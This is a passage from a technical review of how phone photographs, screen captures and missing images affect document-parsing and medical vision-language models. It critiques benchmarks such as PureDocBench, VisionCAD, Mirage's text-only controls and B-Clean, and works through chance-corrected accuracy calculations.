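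MDPBench keeps 680 of its 3,400 images private to discourage developers from training on the test. Every model scored higher on the private images than on the public ones, probably because the private pages are a little easier. This result gives no sign that any model had memorized the public answers.

### General models and specialists

Cui and colleagues conclude that compact specialist models "consistently outperform much larger generalist models under physical stress". Their best specialists do have the highest scores, but the 12 specialists' scores fell by an average of 12.2 points between scans and angled photographs, compared with 2.1 points for the six general models.

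The other parsing tests also found larger average losses for specialist parsers than for general models. On MDPBench, the specialists lost 19.6 points on average and the general models 13.5. Du and colleagues' DocPTBench (November 2025) found that edit distance on English pages rose by an average of 26 points for six parsers and 18 for five general models. These are averages, though, and GPT-5.2, a general model, lost more on MDPBench than most of the specialists did.

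Du and colleagues suggest that many parsers assume text fits in upright rectangles, while general models have probably learned from more varied images. The PaddleOCR-VL models provide some evidence for the first part. On MDPBench's digital pages, the October 2025 version scored 87.6 and version 1.5, from January 2026, scored 87.4. On the matched photographs, they scored 63.6 and 75.2, a difference that the digital pages alone would not have shown. *MDPBench* attributes the improvement to the newer model's ability to outline regions of any shape. The newer version may have had other improvements too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

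DocPTBench is weaker evidence about real photographs than its name suggests. It has three tiers: 981 original pages, 1,381 "photographed" images, and flattened versions of those images. Only 400 of the photographed images are real photographs, showing 100 pages captured in four ways each, and the rest are simulated.

This also makes the two sets less closely matched, because those 100 pages appear once among the originals but five times in the photographed tier, once as a simulation and four times as a photograph. If every image counts equally, they make up 10% of the first set and 36% of the second. If they are also harder than the average page, part of the measured drop in scores would come from their extra weight rather than from the camera. Averaging the scores for each page first, and then averaging across pages, would avoid this.

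### Why Baidu's model leads one test and trails on another

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (May 2026), from Cui and colleagues' own team, leads Real5 with an average of 93.19. On PureDocBench, from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the same model scored 64.46 on clean pages, 59.29 on simulated captures and 54.24 on real captures. The 58 models tested averaged about 69 on the clean pages.

Phone capture can't explain the model's low score on clean pages. Its score fell 10.22 points from the clean pages to the real captures, slightly less than the average of 11.61. The two benchmarks therefore differ mainly in how well the model reads clean pages, rather than in how much its score drops when the pages are photographed.

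The pages themselves are the most likely reason. Real5 uses the public pages of OmniDocBench, which developers routinely use to compare their models. PureDocBench uses new documents, including invoices, medical records and contracts, that language models wrote as web pages, and it takes the correct answers from the underlying code. Models trained before these documents existed cannot have seen them. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 may have adapted too closely to the older test, or may just be bad at the new layouts. Averaged over the three versions of each page, it scored 76.6 on tables but 51.5 on text, so its weakness was mostly in text. GLM-OCR (February 2026), second among the model families on Real5, was also below average on PureDocBench.

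A company should therefore test on its own documents. A vendor's score on familiar public pages may be accurate and still be a poor predictor of performance on the company's receipts.

Cui and colleagues also overstate what was new about their design when they write that WildDoc lacks a one-to-one correspondence with clean originals, which would make it impossible to measure the effect of capture. WildDoc's photographs show pages from existing test sets, and Wang and colleagues report scores on both versions. Real5 does have advantages, because it tests full transcription and keeps each kind of capture in a separate set. But its published results leave out the digital originals, so readers can only compare photographs with scans. That is the right comparison for the expense company, because it tested scans before.

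### Models released since mid-2026

The models WildDoc tested are now old, and most of those tested in Real5 and MDPBench date from early 2026 or before. The September 2026 revision of PureDocBench includes several newer models.

| Model | Released | Clean | Real captures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 79.97 | 75.73 | −4.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 80.45 | 73.59 | −6.86 |
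| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 82.99 | 75.27 | −7.72 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 83.04 | 74.99 | −8.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 74.15 | 61.59 | −12.56 |
| TeleOCR | August 2026 | 87.16 | 69.08 | −18.08 |

The newer models still lose accuracy, by widely varying amounts. TeleOCR, a specialist model, ranked first of 58 on clean pages but eighth on real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth to first.

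These losses have causes besides the camera. The real captures include phone photographs of prints, photocopies and screens, but also screenshots compressed as if someone had shared them on social media. The researchers used a size check to flag 492 pages, mostly long ones, that might have become illegible. Two people examined them and judged 83 of the real images unreadable. Leaving those out raised the scores of all 51 models by an average of 2.32 points, about a fifth of the average loss, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The audit didn't cover the other 983 pages, so a short page ruined by glare could still be in the set.

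Employees will keep sending unreadable photographs, so a company can't discard them in the same way and should count them separately. If people can't read the total either, the employee needs to take a clearer photograph, because a better model won't help.

Matched pairs also help trace individual errors. In one PureDocBench example, GLM-OCR left out the number 11 from a line about years of experience on both the capture and the clean page. In another, it changed the postcode 65926 to 65262 on the capture but copied it correctly from the clean page. Only the postcode error points to the capture, and a single pair isn't conclusive because some models give different outputs when they process the same image again. Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) turned a growth figure of +11% into 112% on a simulated capture but got it right on both the clean page and the real capture. Running each image several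 times would show whether such an error recurs.

### Flattening the page before reading it

Unwarping software flattens the image before the model reads it. The commercial unwarping service that recovered most of DeepSeek-OCR's lost accuracy on DocPTBench also helped other models. The table gives edit distances (lower is better) on English pages and the share of the loss that unwarping recovered.

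| Model | Released | Original | Photographed | Unwarped | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 2025 | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 | 80% |
| MonkeyOCR | 2025 | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 87% |
| olmOCR 2 | 2025 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 38% |
| GLM-4.5V | 2025 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 114% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from flattening because its score had dropped only slightly on the photographed pages. The recovery was also smaller on Chinese pages for all ten models with complete scores, falling from 88% to 41% for olmOCR 2. Blur may do more harm to Chinese characters, which often pack many strokes into a small space, and flattening doesn't remove blur.

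GLM-4.5V did better on the unwarped images than on the originals. Unwarping alone can't explain this, because the original pages were already flat. The service's cropping and enhancement might have helped, as might the different mix of pages in the two tiers. Du and colleagues didn't run the service on the original pages, so their results can't separate these possibilities.

The company should test unwarping for the expense checker by running four sets of images of the same receipts through the whole system: scans, photographs, unwarped photographs and unwarped scans. The unwarped scans would show whether the tool damages images that were already good, or improves them by some means other than flattening. A fifth set, with the photographs cropped and enhanced but not flattened, would show how much the flattening contributes. If cropping and enhancement give most of the benefit, the company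 could use a simpler tool.

The company should then compare results receipt by receipt. Suppose the checker handles 380 of 500 photographed receipts correctly, and 430 after unwarping. The net gain of 50 could consist of 70 receipts it now gets right and 20 it now gets wrong. The company would want to look at those 20, because a flattening tool that cuts off the bottom edge of a long receipt may remove the total.

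Another option is to correct only the images that seem to need it. *FinixDoc* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese financial company Ant Group that rotates, straightens or rescales an image only after a quick check detects a problem. This protects good images, but the check is another component that can fail, so a test of the system has to include the images the check misses as well as those the system corrects.

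### Photographs without a matching original

Ant Group's researchers also built FinixPhoto, a test set of about 300 phone photographs of medical receipts. They took the images from a public 2022 competition and wrote new transcriptions. They don't describe any clean versions of the same receipts, so FinixPhoto isn't a matched test. A low score could come from blur, an unfamiliar form or a difficult table, and the set provides no way to distinguish these causes.

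The photographers for the matched tests, WildDoc and Real5, followed instructions, unlike the people who took these pictures of real receipts. Planned combinations of angle and lighting cover the conditions that researchers thought of, in proportions that they chose. If most of a company's employees take decent photographs and a few take terrible ones, an evenly balanced test set will give the wrong average for that company, even if every photograph in it is realistic.

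The expense company therefore needs both kinds of test. It can estimate how often the checker will be right in use by running it on a sample of photographs that employees have submitted and checking the answers by hand. Where employees still have the paper receipts, the company could scan them to create matched pairs, which would show how many of the errors a scanner would have prevented.

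## Photographs of X-rays, ECGs and other medical images

Doctors in much of the developing world still use X-ray film and send photographs of it to specialists by email or messaging app, as Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *CheXphoto*. Even where X-rays are digital, photographing the screen can be easier than connecting a new tool to a hospital's software. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, may exist only on paper because machines and archives often don't keep the original signal, according to Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition*. Patients also photograph their own skin before deciding whether to see a doctor.

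### What a photograph can lose

A digital X-ray usually stores thousands of grey levels, and a radiologist can adjust the display to bring out the lungs or the bones. A photograph of the screen records only one of these settings, usually in 256 levels. If the ribs look uniformly white on the screen, nobody can recover a faint fracture from the photograph.

Fine texture matters more in medical images than on a receipt, where readers can often guess a blurred letter from its neighbours. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which tested matching chest X-rays with written reports, notes that blur removes fine structure essential for reading the X-rays. For example, the edge of a collapsed lung can appear as a single thin line.

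Reading an ECG also requires knowing its scale. At the usual settings, one millimetre of paper represents 0.04 seconds horizontally and 0.1 millivolts vertically. Under the resizing limits described earlier, a landscape phone photograph shrinks to about 1,270 pixels wide. If an A4 trace fills two-thirds of that width, each millimetre spans fewer than three pixels, and doctors diagnose some heart attacks from a rise of a millimetre or two. Tilt distorts the trace and the printed grid together, so a careful reader can still measure the trace against the grid unless blur or compression has erased the grid's pale lines.

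The patient's name, the date and the marker for left or right often appear at the edge of the image or beside it. Cropping them out protects privacy and removes text that a model could use as a shortcut, but it also removes the easiest way to notice that an image belongs to another patient.

### Chest X-ray classifiers, 2020 to 2025

Phillips and colleagues showed 10,507 digital chest X-rays on a monitor and photographed each with a Nokia phone on a tripod. The computer sent the phone the number of each X-ray, and the phone took a picture only if that number followed the previous one. Without this check, one skipped image could have paired every later photograph with the wrong diagnosis. Between batches, the researchers changed the room, the lighting and the screen's finish. A physician took another 1,000 photographs by hand with an iPhone.

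Each of these photographs is paired with its digital original. CheXphoto also contains 200 photographs of films on a light box, but they show different patients, and the researchers chose 40 images for each of five findings. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, therefore appears in about a fifth of the films, compared with 6% of the Nokia photographs. If a classifier did worse on the films, the cause could be the film or the different mix of patients.

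In *CheXpedition* (2020), an early study, classifiers did almost as well on photographs of X-rays as on the originals, with average AUCs of 0.916 and 0.924. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) then tested eight classifiers from different groups on the photographs in CheXphoto without further tuning, and several did worse than on the originals. *CheXternal* (2021) found a statistically significant drop for all eight models it tested, averaging 0.036 on a correlation measure that runs from −1 to 1. Three were significantly worse than radiologists. The other five showed no significant difference, but this does not establish that they were as good.

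In *CheXwhatsApp*, Antony, Porana and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of WhatsApp compression by pairing original chest X-rays with compressed copies, 141,804 images in all. They report that compression made models' predictions less stable, and that their dataset helped to reduce the problem. A clinic that receives X-rays by WhatsApp needs to test how compression, as well as the camera, affects a model's predictions.

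All of these are tests of classifiers, which return a score for each condition on a fixed list. A vision-language system that writes a report can fail in more ways.

### VisionCAD

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VisionCAD*, tested both kinds of output on images captured from a screen. Their camera, a Microsoft Azure Kinect, recorded a whole consumer-grade monitor from 50 to 60 centimetres away, roughly where a radiologist's eyes would be. Software found the monitor, corrected the perspective, and cropped away the toolbars and patient information. A neural network then restored the image. It had been trained on 22,975 pairs of originals and captures, with the captures taken under different lighting and from different angles.

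The classifier was Ark+, a model specialized in chest X-rays. The table gives its AUC on 811 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public set of X-rays with radiologists' reports.

| Condition | Original | Raw capture | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 0.799 | 0.728 | 0.788 |
| Pneumonia | 0.743 | 0.634 | 0.733 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.858 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| Fracture | 0.763 | 0.654 | 0.731 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.901 |

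Restoration recovered about 85% of the average loss. The remaining loss on devices was statistically significant. The one on fractures was larger but uncertain.

The average loss from raw capture, 0.071, is about nine times the loss in *CheXpedition*. Differences in classifiers and patients may explain part of this gap, but Li and colleagues' camera also captured the whole monitor, which left fewer pixels for the X-ray.

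The results on restored images are probably close to a best case. The researchers kept the test images out of the network's training, but it had trained on captures from the same camera set-up, including 4,500 MIMIC-CXR images. A hospital with another camera or monitor would have to repeat the test. If the camera missed a detail, restoration can only estimate it from similar images, so a tester should check whether restoration erases small abnormalities or adds false ones.

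### Why the classifier's result doesn't settle the reports

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write radiology reports, with and without a list of Ark+'s findings in the prompt. They scored the reports by F1, which combines the share of reported conditions that were correct with the share of true conditions the report included. The table shows the average F1 over ten conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

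| Model and prompt | Original | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, image only | 26.82 | 26.26 |
| GPT-4.1, with Ark+ findings | 35.64 | 34.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image only | 34.04 | 32.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Ark+ findings | 41.41 | 41.29 |

The table has no column for raw captures because Li and colleagues never gave them to the report-writing models. We therefore don't know how much capture harmed the reports or how much restoration helped. We can't infer either from the classifier's recovery, because the two kinds of model may depend on different details of the image.

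Gemini's tiny loss with the Ark+ findings is weak evidence of how well it could read a restored image, because the prompt already contained the classifier's conclusions in words, such as "Likely to have" followed by a disease, and Gemini could have copied them. The image-only rows are a better test of the vision-language models, but the scores in those rows were already low on the original images and had little room to fall.

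Scores for individual conditions also changed more than the averages. Without the findings, GPT-4.1 fell from 17.91 to 9.23 on pneumonia but rose from 40.00 to 45.89 on lung opacity. Across the ten conditions, its score moved up or down by an average of 3.5 points, though the net change was only 0.56. Some of this may be random variation between runs. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between original and restored images, but ten pairs of scores could easily be too few to detect a real difference.

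A good classifier doesn't guarantee a good report, and the clearest example is devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On original images, Ark+ did better on devices than on any other category. Yet adding its findings to the prompt cut GPT-4.1's score for devices on those images from 55.71 to 18.65, while it raised Gemini's from 61.25 to 66.19.

The researchers also compared the wording of the reports with that of the radiologists' reports, and found nearly the same overlap for original and restored images. This is weak evidence of medical accuracy, because one word can reverse a finding, as in "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "no pneumothorax".

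### ECGs on paper

The evidence on photographed ECGs has the same gap. In *From Smartphone to STEMI*, Kachrimanidis, Apostolos and colleagues collected 100 ECGs from emergency patients by smartphone, but such a set isn't a matched test without digital versions of the same ECGs. Two recent tests of vision-language models, *ECG-R1* (2026) and *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (2026), used images drawn by software. I found no matched test of current general models on photographed ECGs or X-rays, though one may exist.

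The nearest evidence comes from simulated damage. Xie and colleagues adapted PULSE and GEM, two vision-language models trained on ECGs, as classifiers and tested them on rendered ECGs with four levels of damage. On structural heart disease, PULSE's AUC fell from 0.793 on clean images to 0.726 at the worst level. The AUC of the researchers' own model, RobECG-CL, fell much less, from 0.738 to 0.715, but was still lower than PULSE's at the worst level. RobECG-CL did overtake PULSE at that level when the task was to identify the patient's sex.

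The rendered images were only 224 pixels square, so an A4 trace would have less than one pixel per millimetre. Even the clean versions were too coarse for measurements of a millimetre, so a clinic can't use the results to judge how photography would affect such measurements. The study's 312 real ECGs were scans rather than photographs.

A two-stage system can first convert the paper trace back into a signal. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.34 decibels on scans, meaning the signal had about 5.4 times the power of the error. On phone photographs and on scans of deteriorated paper, the ratio was between 1.05 and 2.03 decibels, or about 1.3 to 1.6 times. Much of the loss may come from the paper rather than the phone, because the photographs also showed stained, mouldy or otherwise degraded paper, and the scans of deteriorated paper had similarly low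 ratios.

General models also have trouble with clean ECGs. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a specialized network called Queen of Hearts on 36 published ECG images. Of the 24 patients with a blocked heart artery, Queen of Hearts identified 23, Gemini 14 and ChatGPT 13. In *CardioBench* (2026), ECG reading was the weakest task, with an average score of 17.25 across models. As with the report scores, a small drop from such a low score would be weak evidence of robustness.

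Akar and colleagues asked each general model about every ECG five times, and the answers often differed. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 across the models, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. As with documents, a tester would need to run each version of an image several times to separate this variation from an effect of the camera.

A model can also appear robust because it isn't using the image. In *ECG Mirage* (2026), models given a patient's health record as text did not perform consistently better with that patient's ECG than with another patient's.

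### When the patients change too

A skin photograph is rarely a copy of a cleaner image. Lalonde and Ghodrati (2025) point out in *Vision-Language Models and Automated Grading of Atopic Dermatitis* that people take dermatology images with handheld cameras from the start. Researchers therefore tend to compare photographs taken in clinics with those taken by patients, and the two groups usually show different people with different conditions.

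The mix of conditions can change accuracy even if the images are equally good. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

A = Σ w_c × a_c

Here w_c is the share of cases with condition c, and a_c is the system's accuracy on that condition. Suppose a system is right on 90% of eczema cases and 60% of fungal infections. If a clinic's photographs are 80% eczema and 20% fungal infections, the system's overall accuracy is 84%. If patients send in photographs that are 40% eczema and 60% fungal infections, accuracy falls 12 points to 72% because the mix of conditions is different, not because of the patients' cameras.

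How common a disease is also affects how far a doctor can trust a positive result. Suppose an X-ray system detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without it. In a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia, 69% of its positive results are right. In a screening programme where 2% have it, only about 16% of positive results are right, even with identical equipment.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a classifier that uses photographs and 25 items of patient information. The correct diagnosis was among its top three for 73.6% of patients photographed by clinicians and 70.7% of those who took their own photographs, a difference within the margin of error. When they resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the development data, these figures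 rose to 83.6% and 79.1%. They conclude that the mix of conditions, rather than who took the photograph, was the main source of error.

The effect of the mix is convincing, but the study doesn't rule out that patients' photographs reduced the classifier's accuracy. Dermatologists at the hospital were right more often on patient-taken cases (87.3%) than on clinician-taken ones (78.7%), which suggests that the patient-taken cases were easier. Yet where all three dermatologists on a separate panel agreed on the diagnosis, the classifier was right on only 72% of patient-taken cases, compared with 82% of clinician-taken ones. Poorer photographs could have cancelled the advantage of easier cases, though other differences between the patients might also explain the result.

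Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three low- to mid-priced general models on 78 cases. In 68.4% of comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash named at least one condition that either of two dermatologists had listed. A third dermatologist, held out for comparison, did so in 74.4%. Adding patient details such as age and symptoms lowered Gemini's figure to 64.5% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56.8% to 64.1%.

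This wasn't a matched test either, because there were no clinic photographs of the same patients. Dolphin and Knowles kept only the 318 of 716 cases in which all three dermatologists judged the images good enough to assess, then excluded more for other reasons. The test therefore left out many of the photographs most likely to cause problems. The models' stated confidence would not have been a reliable safeguard, because it barely differed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard.

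A clinic could separate the effects by having a patient and a clinician photograph the same rash on the same day. Both photographs would have the same diagnosis, and the clinic could run the system on each with the same patient details.

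## Removing one input: text-only and image-only controls

As the ECG results suggested, a system can look robust because it barely uses its images. A tester checks for this by removing one input and measuring how much accuracy remains.

### Three runs and two baselines

The tester runs the same items three times with the same model, settings and scoring: once with both inputs, once without the image (the text-only control) and once without the question (the image-only control). The next section describes a different kind of test, which replaces the image or hides part of it.

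Each result needs two baselines. The chance baseline is the expected score from picking at random among the allowed answers. The constant-answer baseline is the score from always giving the answer that is most often correct.

Suppose the company tests its expense checker on 1,000 claims, of which 900 match their receipts and 100 don't. Of the false claims, 60 are round numbers, but only 20 of the true ones are. A system that flagged every round number would be right about 60 false claims and 880 true ones, which is 94% of the total. The invented results might look like this:

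| Run or baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receipt and claim | 95% |
| Claim only | 94% |
| Receipt only | 90% |
| Always "matches" | 90% |
| Random choice | 50% |

Adding the receipts raised the score by only one point, to 95%. We would have missed this if we had compared the 95% only with the 50% expected from random choice. The receipt-only run does no better than always giving the same answer, so the pictures alone don't seem to reveal the answers.

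Chance accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026) introduces PoVisLE, a set of questions about images that test knowledge of Polish culture and language. Each multiple-choice question is asked once for every rotation of the options, and the model gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options, a random guesser succeeds with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. Without the images, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.35% on these questions, more than ten times the true baseline of 0.38%. Compared with the usual 25% baseline, the same score would look worse than guessing.

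### Frontier models without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. The benchmarks include VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues call this ratio the mirage score:

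Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

They also write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. Without images, it correctly answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, or 32.1%, and adding the images raised its accuracy by 36.7 points. The gain also exceeded the accuracy without images on MedXpertQA-MM, by a smaller margin. The counts may come from a separate run. They cover nine of the 24 pairings, and the mirage score averages 0.63 over those nine.

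In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, leaving out the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. However, the held-out questions came from the same process as the training questions, so the model could have learned patterns in them from its 100,000 training examples, while the radiologists had no such practice. The result is therefore weak evidence about the model's medical ability, but it shows that a high score on ReXVQA is possible without looking at an X-ray.

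The company could run the same kind of check with little effort by training a simple classifier on the typed claims alone and testing whether it predicts mismatches among claims left out of training. The classifier would find the round-number pattern even if the vision-language system had not exploited it yet.

If a model can answer a question without the image, its answer when given the image doesn't show whether it used the image. These results therefore don't prove that the frontier models ignored the images they were given, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

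### Why the prompt matters

These runs removed the image but kept the original prompt, with its instructions to answer based on the image and, on multiple-choice tests, to select an option. Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with an added notice that "the image has been removed for this question" and a request for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three. GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, better with it in five and equally well in two.

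Asadi and colleagues suggest that models work in two different ways, and that a model answering as if it had an image can exploit patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. This is possible, but the extra instruction that told the model what was missing also asked for a written reason, which may affect the answer. Under either explanation, a control that uses only the guessing prompt can underestimate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it, perhaps because its training data included those benchmarks.

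Refusals complicate the comparison further. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, ran 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers, first with the images and then without. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 20.3% of the questions without images, and GPT-5 declined 11.2%. How much the images seem to help depends on how the tester counts these refusals:

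| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +22.9 | +23.1 |
| Replace with accuracy when forced to guess | +20.1 | +18.1 |
| Leave out | +17.0 | +12.2 |

When Xun and colleagues told the two models to guess on the questions they had refused, the models were right about 25% of the time, close to the 20% expected from chance. The refusals were therefore sensible. This is also a reason to keep the refused questions, because leaving them out discards many of the questions for which the image matters most. The middle row is the fairest comparison with models that always guess.

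PoVisLE may have the same problem. Without images, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.35% on multiple choice and Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode scored 29.08%. Claude may know less about Poland, or it may have declined to answer more often, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

To measure how much the text reveals about the answers, a tester should try several prompts without images and report the highest score. If the goal is instead to learn what will happen when an upload fails, the tester should use the exact prompt from the live system and count refusals separately, since refusing is then the right response. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, and on average the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

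### Correcting for chance

The mirage score does not correct for chance accuracy, which makes text look more useful than it is. If a model scores 70% on a balanced set of yes/no questions with images and 50% without them, it does no better than guessing from the text alone, yet its mirage score is 50/70, or 0.71. VQA-RAD, as Asadi and colleagues used it, consists entirely of yes/no questions, so chance accuracy may partly explain why medical benchmarks had the highest mirage scores.

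A simple correction assumes that the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k) × c

so k = (A − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the k for the text-only run by the k for the full run gives

Corrected ratio = (A_text − c) / (A_both − c)

The next table applies this to two benchmarks with five options per question, so c is 20%.

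| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

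The corrected ratios are still high for two of the three models, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, the correction cuts the ratio almost in half.

The correction has limits. Models often rule out a few options and guess among the rest, which the formula counts as partial knowledge. If the full-input score is close to chance, the denominator is tiny and the ratio means very little. If the correct answers are unevenly distributed, c should be the score of the best constant answer instead of chance.

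### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for removing questions that don't need the image. It runs all the candidate models without images, deletes every question that any of them answers correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models as candidates, it deleted 802 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions.

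Luck alone would delete a lot of them. With five options, a random guesser is wrong 4/5 of the time, so the probability that at least one of three independent guessers is right is

1 − (4/5)³ = 0.488

B-Clean would therefore delete about 49% of the questions in a test whose text gave nothing away.

On the 240 MicroVQA questions left after B-Clean, GPT-5.1 answered 37 (15.4%) correctly with the images. Random guessing would get 48 right on average, and 37 or fewer about 5% of the time. The low score could be bad luck, but the way B-Clean selects questions is a better explanation.

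Suppose the text of a question leads GPT-5.1 to prefer option B, and the image is too difficult for it to interpret, so it picks B both with and without the image. If B were correct, B-Clean would have deleted the question, so B must be wrong. Whenever the model repeats the answer it gave without the image, it is wrong, while a random guesser would still be right a fifth of the time. A model can therefore score below chance on the cleaned set without being worse than a guesser at reading images. Errors in the answer key add to the effect, because a model that gives the true answer without the image is marked wrong, which makes the faulty question more likely to stay in the set.

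B-Clean also discards evidence that a model did use the image. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Just 37 of these are in the cleaned set. B-Clean removed the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image, perhaps by luck.

Asadi and colleagues warn that scores on a cleaned set are only useful for comparing the models that helped to clean it. They treat the changes in model rankings on two of the three benchmarks as significant, but each change was only two models swapping places. After cleaning, the gap between the two models was about five questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and ten out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM. These gaps are too small to support a claim about which model is better.

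### Larger audits of existing benchmarks

Asking a model each question several times reduces the effect of lucky guesses. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks by giving only the text to five small models from different companies and collecting eight responses from each. They deleted yes/no questions with average accuracy above 80% and other questions with average accuracy above 50%, which removed 9,465 items (40.7%). Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

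A random guesser with four options would almost never be right on more than half of 40 independent attempts, but a model's eight responses aren't independent. If each of the five models made one guess and repeated it eight times, about 10% of four-option questions would cross the threshold by luck, which is still far below B-Clean's 49%. However, averaging also leaves a question in the set if one model reliably answers it blind and the other four can't.

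*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, describes a similar audit for its DatBench test suite, using 27 open models. It gives the general formula for the problem with B-Clean. If M guessers choose among N options, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

If 27 models guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 99.96%, so deleting every question that any model got right would leave almost nothing. DatologyAI therefore deletes an open-ended question if a single model answers it correctly without the image, but requires more models to succeed before deleting a multiple-choice question.

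The audit found that models could answer over 70% of VQA v2 without the pictures. One example asks for the colour of a toilet, which is usually white. Researchers had built VQA v2 in 2017 to stop models from succeeding this way, by matching questions with pairs of similar pictures that have different answers. A year later, VQA-CP went further by making the frequency of each answer differ between the training and test questions. Xun and colleagues credit both datasets with exposing how far systems relied on the language of the question.

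The 70% is the share of questions that at least one of the 27 models answered correctly without seeing the picture, so it greatly overstates how well any one model would do. A model that always gives the same answer to a question can be right for only one picture in each pair, so it can't exceed 50% on complete pairs. The pool can, because some models will say "yes" and others "no". The figure is still useful for choosing which questions to delete.

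### Counting changes question by question

A tester can also keep every question and record whether the model answers it correctly with and without the image. Xun and colleagues sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model was right only with the image, only without it, in both cases or in neither. The net effect of the images is the share of questions right only with the image minus the share right only without it.

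| Model | Right both times | Only with image | Only without | Wrong both times | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.2 | 26.6 | 3.7 | 16.6 | +22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 33.1 | +4.7 |
| Lingshu 32B (medical) | 31.7 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 48.2 | +7.5 |
| Hulu-Med 4B (medical) | 14.8 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 68.9 | +0.3 |

With images, Claude Sonnet 4 scored well above Lingshu 32B (59.4% against 45.5%), but the images improved its score less. A buyer who wanted a system that reads medical images would not learn this from the overall scores.

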